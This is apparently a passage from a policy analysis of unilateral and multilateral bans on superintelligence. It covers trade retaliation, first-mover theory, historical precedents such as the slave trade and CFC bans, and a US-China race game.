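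A law against superintelligence would cost a country little for now, because it would take no existing product off the market. For the same reason, it would stop almost nothing today. A developer could keep increasing the size of its training runs until it came close to the legal limit.

Some of the objections to a data-centre ban also apply to a ban on superintelligence alone. An American developer could take its superintelligence project abroad, and Chinese developers could continue theirs. Leahy and Alfour themselves write that no plan can prevent superintelligence if it leaves adversaries free to build it, and a unilateral ban of either kind would leave them free to do so. The value of the narrower ban therefore depends mostly on whether it leads other countries to act.

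Choosing a ban's scope thus involves the same tradeoff as choosing a country. In the earlier example, Belmark's ban on frontier development ended 35% of the world's total, at great cost to Belmark. If Belmark banned only superintelligence, the ban would cost it very little this year but would also have almost no direct effect, much like a broad ban in a country that hosts little frontier development.

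The narrow ban costs little when the law passes, but keeping it becomes more expensive with time. It begins to restrict work in Belmark when a developer there is close to superintelligence, which is also when the expected profits are largest and a foreign rival may be just behind. Parliament would then face great pressure to repeal it.

ControlAI's British draft goes further than Leahy and Alfour's distinction would allow, because it also restricts automated AI research and work on stronger models, whatever other countries do. Leahy and Alfour's definition of precursors covers both, since it includes techniques as well as equipment. Restricting them makes practical sense because a court that waited for superintelligence to exist would be too late. These clauses would cost Britain little, but in the United States they would restrict work that the leading companies are doing now.

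A ban that covers only superintelligence could also cost more than it seems to, and stop more, if the hope of building superintelligence attracts the investment. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy say that nearly $1 trillion of worldwide spending on data centres this year has a single goal, transformative AI. A developer might, for example, be deciding whether to spend $100 billion on a new site. It expects to earn $90 billion from ordinary AI products, in today's money. It also sees a 2% chance that the site will lead to superintelligence worth $1 trillion to the company, which adds $20 billion. The total is $110 billion, so it builds. If a ban removes the $20 billion, the developer doesn't build. If the ordinary products were worth $105 billion, it would build with or without the ban.

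It is uncertain how much investment resembles the first case. In Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's model, a 100-megawatt American data centre is worth about $10 billion over its life, and the revenue comes from selling time on its chips. This suggests that many sites would pay for themselves without superintelligence. But the developers who hope to build superintelligence are among the largest buyers of chip time, so the price depends partly on their hopes. The table above therefore has the narrowest ban ending a tenth of investment rather than none.

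A developer that still thought superintelligence was worth pursuing might build the same site in a country without a ban. The country with the ban would then lose the investment without delaying superintelligence. Changes in share prices as a bill advanced would give some idea of how much investors were counting on superintelligence, though other news would also affect prices.

### Retaliation by trading partners

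Canada's digital services tax shows how quickly American pressure can work. Canada announced the tax in 2020 because large technology companies might otherwise pay no tax on revenue they earned from Canadians. It said it would have preferred an international agreement (official statement, reproduced by the customs brokers' association CSCB, 2025). The tax came into force in 2024 and covered revenue going back to 2022 (Orbitax, *Canada Rescinding Digital Services Tax to Advance Trade Negotiations with U.S*, 2025). The first payments were due by 30 June 2025.

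On Friday 27 June, President Donald Trump said he was ending all trade talks with Canada in retaliation for its digital services tax, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Drops Tax That Infuriated Trump to Restart Talks* (2025). Canada had spent five years on the tax but gave way in about two days, late on Sunday, hours before the payments fell due. The government said it would rescind the tax in anticipation of a wider trade arrangement, according to Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025). It stopped collecting the tax at once and promised a law to repeal it. In return, Trump agreed to resume talks, aiming for a deal by 21 July, but Canada had no guarantee of one.

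The European Union faced similar pressure in 2026. On 23 July it fined Google €890 million for breaking its Digital Markets Act, a law on competition between large online platforms. The next day Trump announced an investigation of the EU's trade practices and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" (Superville and Binkley 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). He also said the penalties on American companies would "be entirely reversed". The investigation was to use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president tax imports from countries whose practices the United States finds unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory.

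Retaliation of this kind can hurt people who have nothing to do with technology. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne over France's 3% digital services tax, according to 冯's *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (2026). It can also target AI developers. The US Trade Representative warned of fees or restrictions on European services and named the French company Mistral AI among the firms that had long enjoyed access to the American market, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*.

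These cases show that the current US government will use trade to defend its technology companies, and that a close trading partner may give in before any new tariff takes effect. But France had collected its tax since 2019 and still had it when Trump threatened tariffs on its wine. ITIF (2026), a think tank that favours retaliation, noted that the United States had also suspended the retaliation that followed its 2019 investigations of such taxes. Canada was in wider trade talks, which gave it an unusually strong reason to drop one policy quickly.

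None of these disputes was about a ban on superintelligence. Digital taxes and competition fines take money from American companies that already sell products or services, whereas a ban would take nothing from them at first and could treat domestic and foreign developers alike. Equal treatment might help a country such as South Korea, which according to ITIF has promised the United States not to discriminate against American companies in its digital services policy. It would offer less protection against Section 301, which also covers practices that the United States merely considers unreasonable. A law that kept current American models out of a country, or fined their makers a tenth of their worldwide turnover, would be much more like the policies that have already drawn threats.

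The expected cost of retaliation is the chance of it multiplied by the damage. A retaliatory tariff might be similar in size to the 10–12.5% tariffs that the United States put on dozens of countries in July 2026 in a separate dispute about forced labour. If a country's sales to the United States were worth 5% of its GDP and an extra tariff at that rate cost it a tenth of those sales, the damage would be 0.5% of GDP. With a 10% chance of retaliation, the expected cost would be 0.05% of GDP. Each country's chance of facing retaliation might be lower if several countries adopted the ban together. For Arvia, even 0.05% could exceed everything it would lose in AI investment, and its government would also have to be ready for the full 0.5% loss.

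## Judging whether other countries would follow: theory and earlier first movers

In the earlier example, if Arvia's ban raised the chance of a ban in Belmark by 0.7 percentage points, it would achieve about as much through that influence as it does at home. If it lowered the chance by 0.7 points, the two effects would cancel out. The value of a small host's ban therefore depends mostly on how larger countries would react. Economists have modelled such reactions for pollution and tested them in experiments. Several countries have also banned something before the rest of the world did.

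### How a good example can backfire

Governments that cut pollution alone often hope to set an example. The economist Michael Hoel showed in *Global environmental problems* (1991) why other countries may respond by cutting less. According to Brandt's summary of the result in *Unilateral actions* (2003), total pollution at best falls by less than the leader's own cut, and at worst rises. Hoel concluded that an environmental group might be unwise to push its government to act alone.

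Suppose that two similar countries, A and B, pollute the same sea. If together they cut their pollution by Q tonnes, each gains 12Q − Q²/2 million dollars. Each also pays q² million for its own cut of q tonnes. The first tonne is worth almost $12 million to each country, and every further tonne about $1 million less. B does best for itself if it cuts

q_B = (12 − q_A) ÷ 3

and the same formula holds for A with the letters exchanged. Left to themselves, both countries cut 3 tonnes. If A decides to cut 6, B cuts only 2, because A has already done the most valuable part of the cleaning.

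| | A's cut | B's cut | Total cut | A's net gain | B's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each does what suits it | 3 | 3 | 6 | $45m | $45m |
| A leads | 6 | 2 | 8 | $28m | $60m |
| Treaty with equal cuts | 4 | 4 | 8 | $48m | $48m |

A's extra 3 tonnes of cuts reduce total pollution by only 2 tonnes, and they leave A worse off and B better off. They also make an agreement harder to reach, as Hoel also warned. Before A acted, both countries would have signed the treaty, since it raised each one's gain from $45 million to $48 million. Now B gets $60 million without a treaty, so it will refuse to sign unless A pays it at least $12 million. A could recover its bargaining position by threatening to go back to cutting 3 tonnes, but a government that has just banned something on principle can't easily make that threat.

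*Leadership in Climate Change Mitigation*, by Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues, gives the general rule. For each extra tonne the leader cuts, the follower cuts b/(b + c) tonnes less, where b measures how fast the value of further cuts falls and c how fast their cost rises. In the example, b is 1 and c is 2, so B cuts a third of a tonne less for each extra tonne A cuts.

Schwerhoff and colleagues assume that b is positive, as it usually is for pollution. It might be negative for superintelligence. If 99 developers out of 100 stop, the last could still build it, so stopping that one is worth more than stopping the first. With b at −1 and c at 4, the formula gives +1/3, meaning the follower cuts one more tonne for every three more that the leader cuts. This would help a large host more than a small one like Arvia, whose ban leaves Belmark facing almost as many other developers as before. But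 each developer that stops also leaves more customers and chips for those that continue, which pushes in the other direction.

### What a follower can learn from a leader

Schwerhoff and colleagues distinguish nine ways other countries may react to a leader in climate policy. One is free riding. Two others, cheaper fuel abroad and the relocation of industry, are forms of leakage. The remaining six lead other countries to cut emissions more. Followers may adopt the leader's technology, copy a law that works, or see that the cost is bearable. They may also infer that the leader knows something they don't, return what they regard as a favour, or come to see the policy as normal conduct for a respectable country. Schwerhoff and colleagues think these six may well outweigh leakage, but say most of the effects are difficult to quantify.

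Other governments would learn from a first law against superintelligence whether prosecutors could work with the definition, whether foreign companies withdrew their models, and whether the United States retaliated. They could learn this about as well from Arvia as from a larger country, but Arvia could not show them what happens when a country closes the main business of several of its largest firms. Schwerhoff and colleagues expect a leader to have more influence if it designs policy well, has credibility abroad and has an economy like those of the biggest polluters. The last of these counts against Arvia and in favour of a country with at least one serious developer.

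Brandt gets a more hopeful result than Hoel by changing what the follower knows. In this model, cutting pollution costs about the same everywhere, but only one country has learned that the cost is low. It can convince the others by making a large cut, if a country with high costs would never have made one that large. An announcement won't convince them, because they can't check it. Brandt (2013) reaches a similar conclusion for a country that privately knows how much damage pollution does.

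By this reasoning, a ban is a weak signal if the country gives up little by adopting it. Arvia would lose almost nothing by banning superintelligence whether or not the danger was real, so Belmark would learn little about the danger from Arvia's decision. A country that gave up a leading laboratory would be more convincing. A government that gives up little could partly make up for this by having unusually good evidence. For instance, other governments would learn more from a British ban that followed from the AI Security Institute's findings than from the same ban in a country without such an institute.

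Brandt also describes a trap for first movers that resembles the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder at an auction to have overestimated what the item is worth. Suppose ten governments each estimate how far their own ban would raise the chance of one in Belmark. The true figure is 1 percentage point for all of them, but their estimates run from 0 to 4. The government that estimated 4 is the most likely to go first, and its ban will have a quarter of the effect it expected. A country that is more optimistic than its neighbours should therefore lower its estimate before it acts, and so should campaigners who pick a country because its politicians are confident that others will follow.

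### Leading by example in experiments

In a typical public-goods game, four people receive 25 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, or 1.6 in all. The group does best if everyone gives everything, but each person loses 0.6 on every token they give. To study leadership, experimenters have one person give first and let the other three see the amount before they choose.

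Güth, Levati and colleagues (2007), in *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, found that groups gave more when one member went first, and more still when this leader could exclude somebody from the group. Groups with leaders also earned more, but when members had to agree on having a leader, only a minority of groups did.

Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, tested why people follow a first mover. They paired people up and varied whether a contribution was worth nothing, enough to benefit the pair but not the giver, or enough to benefit the giver as well. When only the first player knew the value, the second tended to copy the first, and pairs contributed more than when both chose at the same time. When both players knew the value from the start, going first made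 no difference to the total. Leading worked in this experiment because it gave the second player information, as in Brandt's model, and fairness seems to have added little.

Moxnes and van der Heijden (2003) ran a game closer to Hoel's problem in *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment*. Players could invest in something that paid them but harmed the whole group. When a leader had set a good example, followers invested an average of 13% less than when there was no leader, a small shift in the leader's direction.

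These results only modestly support a small country going first. In the four-person game above, a token is worth the same however many are already in the pot, so b is zero in the formula and Hoel's kind of free riding can't occur. In the two-person game in *Sequential vs. simultaneous contributions to public goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2010), further contributions did lose value, and total contributions were lower when one player went first. Most of these games also have equal players, whereas Belmark hosts 140 times as much frontier development as Arvia. Nobody has tested whether people follow an example when it costs them 140 times as much as it cost the leader.

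### The slave trade

Denmark was the first European state to outlaw its Atlantic slave trade, in an edict of 1792 that took effect in 1803. It gave up little, because Danish ships carried about 1% of the people Europeans shipped across the Atlantic and the forts on the African coast were expensive to keep. The authorities were also convinced that Britain and France would soon abolish the trade and then put pressure on smaller countries, so they acted first to avoid a clash. Britain abolished its own trade in 1807, 15 years after the Danish edict. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, find that the causes of British abolition were almost entirely domestic, which suggests that the Danish example had little influence.

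Britain was the largest slave-trading country when it banned the trade in 1807. Its ships had carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and its colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign against the trade cost Britain about 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Enforcement through diplomacy, courts and naval patrols cost only 0.05% of national income. The largest losses were business from the slave trade and from supplying it with goods (0.55%), and exports to the British West Indies (0.54%). The estimate also includes 0.09% for compensating slave owners after Parliament freed their slaves in 1833.

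The eight items that Kaufmann and Pape list add up to 1.95%, but they give the total as 1.78%. The difference equals the 0.17% they list for lost exports to West Africa, which they may have left out because it overlaps with the supplies sold to slave traders. With either total, most of the cost came from giving up business that competitors continued. Sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter in 35 years, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

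The British wrongly expected other nations to follow quickly, which fits Brandt's curse of the first mover. The United States banned slave imports in 1808, but until 1862 it did almost nothing to stop slave traders from using its flag. Traders from other countries took over much of the trade Britain gave up. Slave ships brought 771,000 people to the main importing countries in the 1790s and still carried an average of 525,000 per decade from 1811 to 1850. That fall of about a third was much smaller than Britain's former share of the trade.

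Britain then spent decades forcing the other slave-trading countries to stop. At the peak, around 1850, over 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet was on anti-slavery patrol. The patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). Traders shipped far more people, 2.1 million, between 1811 and 1850. The trade shrank much more when Brazil, by then the largest market, acted against imports in 1850, and it ended after Cuba did the same in 1867. Both acted under British coercion, which included a short war with Brazil. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80% of the trade. About 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mostly from disease, and it led to war scares with the United States and Spain.

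Kaufmann and Pape use domestic politics to explain why Britain kept up its campaign against the slave trade for 60 years, even though the first 40 achieved little. Protestant Dissenters formed the core of the movement. They saw slavery as one of several evils for which God would punish England, and at times they held the balance of power between the two main parties. They wanted Britain out of the trade even if no other country followed. A superintelligence ban that a parliament passed only because it expected other countries to follow would be easier to repeal if they didn't than one whose supporters wanted it regardless.

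### Aerosol sprays

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that propelled most aerosol sprays, could destroy the ozone layer. Sweden announced a ban on CFC sprays in January 1978. Two months later the United States adopted a ban on all but essential uses that took effect in stages from October. Sweden accounted for a tiny share of the world's CFCs, while the United States had produced nearly half of them in the mid-1970s. Sprays were the largest use.

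The American ban on CFC aerosols cost little because manufacturers could switch to hydrocarbon gases, which were cheaper, or sell pumps and roll-ons. It had a large direct effect at a low cost, which makes it an exception to the usual dilemma. Canada and Norway passed similar bans within about three years. The European Community, whose chemical companies competed with American ones, did less. In 1980 it agreed to cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by 30% from 1976 levels and to stop adding production capacity.

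World CFC production fell for several years and then rose again because demand was growing for refrigerators, foams and solvents, which the spray bans didn't cover. The Montreal Protocol set global limits in 1987, two years after scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The spray bans may have helped indirectly. American manufacturers expected more regulation at home, and in 1986 they began supporting international limits, which would also bind their foreign competitors. AI companies under a national ban would have the same reason to want other countries to adopt it.

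### Biological and nuclear weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, and the United States closed one of the world's largest offensive programmes and destroyed its stocks. The country lost little military strength, because it kept its nuclear weapons and many officers doubted that biological weapons were of much use in battle. Other countries' response looked quick and almost complete. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, and nearly every country now belongs to it.

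The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and had assumed the Americans were only hiding their work better.

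The convention provided for no inspections, so neither side could check what the other was doing. The Soviet Union wrongly suspected the United States, which wrongly trusted the Soviet signature. A first mover's sincerity has little effect when other countries can't verify it. A ban on superintelligence would be easier to check in one respect, because frontier training needs large data centres, which are harder to hide than a germ laboratory. But an outsider who can see a data centre still doesn't know what its chips are computing.

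The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has had the opposite problem, because its members comply but had no nuclear weapons to give up when they joined. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the treaty. It came into force in January 2021, and more than 70 countries have joined. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and neither has any member of NATO, so the treaty has not directly reduced the number of warheads. Supporters hope that it will gradually make the weapons disreputable. Nine years is too short to rule that out, given that Brazil acted against the slave trade 43 years after Britain, but nobody is pressing the nuclear powers the way Britain pressed Brazil.

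The treaty also shows why the number of followers can mislead. If nine other countries of the same size followed Arvia in passing a ban, the ten bans together would end 2.5% of the world's frontier development at the same leakage rate, while Belmark's alone would end 35%. Whoever chooses the first country should weight each possible follower by the direct effect of its own ban, and give extra weight to refuge countries.

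### Australia's social media ban

Australia's law keeping under-16s off social media is the best recent example of a policy that spread from a small country. Parliament passed it in November 2024, and it took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms can be fined up to A$49.5 million for breaking it, according to Hiru News' *From Australia to Europe, countries move to curb children's social media access* (2026). Australia has about 0.3% of the world's population, and the companies that lost young users are mostly American, so the country gave up little.

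Other governments took an interest before the law came into force. UNICEF's *Drawing a line in digital spaces* (2026) reports that only a few countries were considering age limits in early 2025, but almost 40 jurisdictions were discussing, proposing, adopting or implementing them a year later. Perrino's *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (2026) puts the number formally exploring restrictions above 60 by October 2026. It counts only seven countries that had implemented bans, and eleven that had at least passed national restrictions.

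Those eleven include Australia and China, which has limited children's access in stages since 2019 (Ayobami, 2026, *Countries move to ban social media for children*). That leaves nine possible followers within two years of the Australian vote: Brazil, Egypt, Gabon, Indonesia, Malaysia, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and Vietnam. Their laws vary. Brazil, for example, requires platforms to link under-16s' accounts to their parents'. Malaysia postponed its ban from June 2026 to January 2027 after companies declined to do the identity checks.

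Some countries that wanted to follow have been unable to. The French parliament approved a social media ban for under-15s in July 2026, but in August the country's top court blocked it as an infringement of free expression. Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have ruled out or opposed a full ban. The United States, home to most of the large platforms, has no national ban, though from early 2027 California will stop platforms offering addictive features to under-16s.

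It is hard to know how many of the nine acted because of Australia. Jonathan Haidt, an American professor, had already proposed a ban for under-16s in a best-selling book in 2024, and parents in many countries had the same worries. PISM's *Bans on children's access to social media* describes such limits as one of the few politically acceptable ways to regulate large technology companies. Some governments would probably have passed them without Australia's example, though perhaps later. The same problem would arise with superintelligence. If an AI disaster led five countries to pass bans in a year, people might wrongly credit the first country with persuading the other four.

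The countries that followed Australia can't have been copying a ban that was proven to work. Perrino cites research by the Australian regulator and a British Medical Journal study, which found that more than 80% of under-16s were still using social media accounts in the first few months. *Australia sees teenagers return to social media despite world's first usage ban* (Purnell, 2026) reported that 26% of Australians aged 13 to 15 were on TikTok in July 2026, one percentage point fewer than before the ban. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said it had removed more than 1.5 million accounts in the first year (Geo News, *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5m teen accounts*, 2026), but many teenagers evidently opened new ones or kept others. A law can therefore spread because it is popular, even if it has little effect in the country that passed it first.

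Campaigners for a superintelligence ban could take some encouragement from this speed, but a country can benefit from a social media age limit even if others don't adopt one. If France enforced a limit, it would keep French children off social media whatever Germany did. A superintelligence ban protects a country only if the countries with leading developers also join, so a government has much less reason to adopt one while they stay out.

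### What the bans that spread had in common

The table lists the cases from the cheapest for the first mover to the most expensive. The order of the middle rows is approximate.

| First mover | What it gave up | Share of the activity | Who followed, and how soon | Effect on the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear ban treaty members, 2017 | No weapons | None | Over 70 countries joined by late 2026; no nuclear-armed state | None on the number of warheads |
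| Denmark, 1792 | A minor trade | About 1% | Britain after 15 years, for its own reasons | Very small |
| Sweden, 1978 | CFC sprays, with cheap substitutes | Tiny | United States two months later, independently | Very small |
| Australia, 2024 | Little; the platforms are mostly foreign | 0.3% of world population | Up to nine countries within two years | Small so far |
| United States, 1978 | CFC sprays, with cheap substitutes | Nearly half of CFC production | Canada and Norway in about three years; all CFC uses in a 1987 treaty | Large for sprays |
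| United States, 1969 | One kind of weapon | One of the largest programmes | Convention in under three years; nearly all countries since | Ended the US programme; the Soviet one grew |
| Britain, 1807 | About 1.8% of national income a year | 52% | Brazil after 43 years and Cuba after 60, under coercion | Ended the trade after 60 years |

No small first mover in the table clearly changed the policy of the largest host. Britain and the United States soon adopted bans similar to those of Denmark and Sweden, but they had their own campaigns and reasons for doing so. Where a ban greatly reduced the activity, the first mover had been one of the largest participants. Seven first movers are too few to prove a rule, but they don't support an estimate for Arvia of more than a point or two.

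The aerosol bans were easy to copy mainly because cheap substitutes existed. For superintelligence, the nearest substitute is AI that stays below the legal limit. If today's models can provide most of the medical and economic gains that people hope for, other countries would lose little by following. If the large gains require AI above the limit, following would be a much greater sacrifice, as giving up sugar would have been in 1807.

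Other countries also have to be able to see that the first mover is complying. Anyone could read the ingredients on a spray can, and a competitor could test them, but Soviet officials couldn't check Nixon's word. Market size helped the United States in 1978, because a company that wanted to sell sprays to Americans had to develop one without CFCs and could then sell it anywhere. A large market would help less against superintelligence. A developer hoping for enormous power or wealth might not care about losing sales in one country, and it could train the system without selling anything there.

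The slave trade had no cheap substitute and ended mainly because Britain could enforce its policy abroad. Most countries that might ban superintelligence first have no means of enforcement comparable to the Royal Navy. The United States has some such power through its export controls, and countries that control a chokepoint in chip production may have some too.

These cases probably make first movers look more successful than they are, because people forget the first movers that failed. In October 2011 Denmark introduced the world's first tax on saturated fat. Shoppers drove to Germany for cheaper butter, few if any countries copied the tax, and it was gone by January 2013. A fair sample would include many laws like this, so the true rate at which countries follow a first mover must be lower than the rate among famous examples, though nobody has a list from which to calculate it.

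Until somebody does, a chooser can work with a guessed range. A ban by a country like Arvia might change the chance of a Belmark ban by anything from a fall of half a percentage point to a rise of one point, which would put the follow-on effect between −0.175% and +0.35% of the world's frontier development. Adding the direct effect of 0.25% gives a total between 0.075% and 0.6%. Even on this fairly optimistic view of Arvia's influence, its ban would be worth less than a fiftieth of Belmark's.

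None of these first movers had to worry that a rival would use the banned activity to gain a permanent advantage over it. Britain's competitors took over its sugar markets, but its navy remained the strongest. Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept nuclear missiles. A government that expects the first superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would see another country's ban as improving its own chance to win, and might speed up its work.

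## Whether the United States or China could gain by stopping alone

If the United States banned frontier development alone, China could probably take the lead within months and continue towards superintelligence. The United States would have given up its lead for a short delay. That could still be worthwhile if a race between two countries is much more dangerous than development by one, or if an American ban made a Chinese one much more likely. If China stopped alone, it would give up less than the United States would, but its ban would also prevent less development.

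### How long the United States could stop

A country's lead is how long it can stop before the second-placed country catches up. If the United States had a six-month lead and permanently banned development on 1 January, Chinese developers would draw level around 1 July and then move ahead. If American developers instead stopped only until the end of April, they would still be about two months ahead when they restarted.

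Few estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI are given in months. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, put Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, four months behind the leading American ones, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. Brookings' estimate of several months or more is less precise but consistent with Mozilla's.

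Other estimates compare test scores. Bloomberg Intelligence found Chinese models 6% behind American ones in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper, and its figure may come from different tests, so the gap may not have halved since June.

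Converting a score gap into months requires knowing how fast scores rise. A 3% gap means a three-month lead if the best score rises by 1% a month, but a six-month lead if it rises by 0.5%. Strong models also get similar scores on a test that has become too easy for them, which makes the lead look smaller than it is.

The American lead looks much longer when measured by compute. The United States has about seven times China's share of the compute added since 2022. If American compute stood still and China's grew at the recent world rate of 3.3 times a year, China would need about 20 months to catch up. The lead in chipmaking may be longer still. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But he was defending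 American export controls at the time, so he had a reason to stress how well they work.

These measures differ partly because some developers get better results from a chip than others. Bloomberg Intelligence describes American laboratories as using large amounts of compute to get the best possible performance, while Chinese companies accept slightly weaker models that cost less to make. A follower can also save effort by repeating what the leader has already shown to work. Comparisons of published models also leave out whatever companies on either side have not released.

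Comparing models is the better way to estimate when China would catch up, and three months to a year seems reasonable. Compute matters more after that, because it limits how fast China could advance with nobody to follow.

### The catch-up argument

Some of the strongest supporters of a worldwide halt do not think the leading country would achieve much by halting alone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team believes that superintelligence built with present methods would lead to human extinction. But it thinks a halt by the leader alone would most likely be insufficient, because the second-place country would catch up and then continue as before. It adds that a partial halt slows the most cautious developers while reckless ones race ahead.

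The team therefore wants an agreement that includes both the United States and China from early on. No country close to the frontier would then be left outside to catch up. Members could refuse to sell chips to everyone else and forbid their citizens to help a banned project abroad. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable its hardware.

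Opponents of a ban also expect China to continue. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in October 2025 that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (reported in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). The institute cited the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

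If nobody can control superintelligence, China would gain no advantage by building it, and both countries would suffer. If China could control it, the United States would lose by stopping alone, but one of the main reasons for a ban would be weaker. Either way, a broad ban would also cause the military and economic losses that Leahy and Alfour fear.

Both arguments assume that China would carry on. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Wu's roadmap is only one company's plan. But even without a national project, Chinese companies could catch up with a country that had stopped, just by continuing their present work.

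How long an American ban delays superintelligence depends on China's speed as well as the American lead. Suppose American developers are three years from superintelligence and four months ahead of Chinese developers. If Chinese developers are equally fast, they need four months to match today's American models and another 36 to reach superintelligence. The ban then delays superintelligence by four months, and Chinese developers build it instead of American ones. If Chinese developers work at half the American speed, the last stage takes them 72 months instead of 36, and the delay is 40 months.

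Chinese developers have recently been catching up with American ones, which suggests that they progress at least as fast. Some of that speed may come from following American work, though, and they would lose it once they were in front. But they might gain American chips and researchers after a US ban, so a ban with strict export controls would delay them longer.

### A game between a leader and a follower

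Roussel and colleagues use game theory to ask when a state would gain by pausing. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligence. In their game, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each chooses once whether to race or to pause. Five quantities determine the result:

- Δ, the capability gap, is how far the leader is ahead. Zero means that the two states are level.
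- σ, technological uncertainty, is how little the gap settles the outcome. When σ is close to zero, even a tiny lead guarantees a win.
- s, the safety level, is the chance that the winner keeps control of what it builds. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, which leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe.
- W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
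- C is the cost of losing control, measured against the value of winning safely. If C is 10, losing control is ten times as bad as a safe win is good.

A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does. If the winner loses control, both states get −C. Roussel and colleagues took the 15% from surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely, so the figure is more useful as an example than as a measurement.

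When both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

With a lead of 0.2 and uncertainty of 0.1, the leader has an 88% chance of winning. A state that races while its rival pauses gains 1 − s, or 0.15, on the same scale as the lead. If the leader pauses, its effective lead therefore shrinks to 0.05, and its chance of winning falls to 62%. Nobody has converted this scale into months, but if a lead of 0.2 meant four months, pausing would be like giving up three of them.

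Pausing against a racing rival is the better choice if

C ≥ [s × W ÷ (1 − s)] × (e^((1 − s)/σ) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

where P is the state's own chance of winning if both race. With s at 0.85, W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the first two factors multiply to 19.7. For two level states, P is one half, and the threshold is 19.7 × 0.5 − 1, or 8.9. Each would pause alone only if losing control were at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. The table adds the results for a lead of 0.2.

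| | Either of two level states | Leader by 0.2 | Follower by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning if both race | 50% | 88% | 12% |
| Chance of winning if it pauses and the rival races | 18% | 62% | 3% |
| Lowest C at which it pauses against a racing rival | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |
| Lowest C at which it pauses if the rival pauses too | 1.6 | Any | 3.6 |

The leader needs much less persuading than the follower, because it has a good chance of winning even when it is careful. The follower's threshold is 16.4 while the leader races but falls to 3.6 if the leader pauses. The follower would still win 38% of the time by racing against a paused leader, but it would create nearly all the danger itself.

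Roussel and colleagues distinguish four outcomes, which they call worlds. In Preemption, both states race, and in Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. In Trust, it is stable for both states to race or for both to pause, so each state does whatever it expects the other to do.

If one state leads by 0.2, both race when C is below 1.4, only the leader pauses when C is between 1.4 and 3.6, and both pause when it is above 3.6. If the two are level, both race when C is below 1.6 and both pause when it is above 8.9. Between those two values, the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause.

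The thresholds are sensitive to the other numbers. If the loser of a safe race kept 30% of the winner's benefit, the threshold for level states would fall from 8.9 to 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 would lower it to 2.2, because a burst of speed would then have less effect on who wins.

This seems to be a strong argument for an American ban. Anyone who thinks that losing control could kill everybody would put C far above 1.4. If the United States is ahead by about 0.2, it should stop regardless of what China does, and China should then stop too if it puts C above 3.6.

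### Why the pause in the game is not a ban

In Roussel and colleagues' game, the leader pauses and still builds superintelligence first 62% of the time. They describe pausing as a temporary halt to maximise safety, but they model it in their formulas as a slower, perfectly safe way of competing. A country that bans superintelligence and keeps the ban, however, has no chance of building it first.

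The answer changes if that chance is zero. If the winner takes everything and both states race, the leader expects 0.88 × 0.85 − 0.15C, or about 0.75 − 0.15C. If it bans superintelligence while its rival races, it expects −0.15C. Racing is therefore better by about 0.75, whatever the value of C. With C at 10, the leader expects about −0.75 from racing and −1.5 from a ban. With C at 1,000, it expects about −149.25 and −150.

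For any winner's advantage, racing beats a lone ban by

P × s × W

which is the country's chance of winning, times the chance that it keeps control, times what it gains by being the winner.
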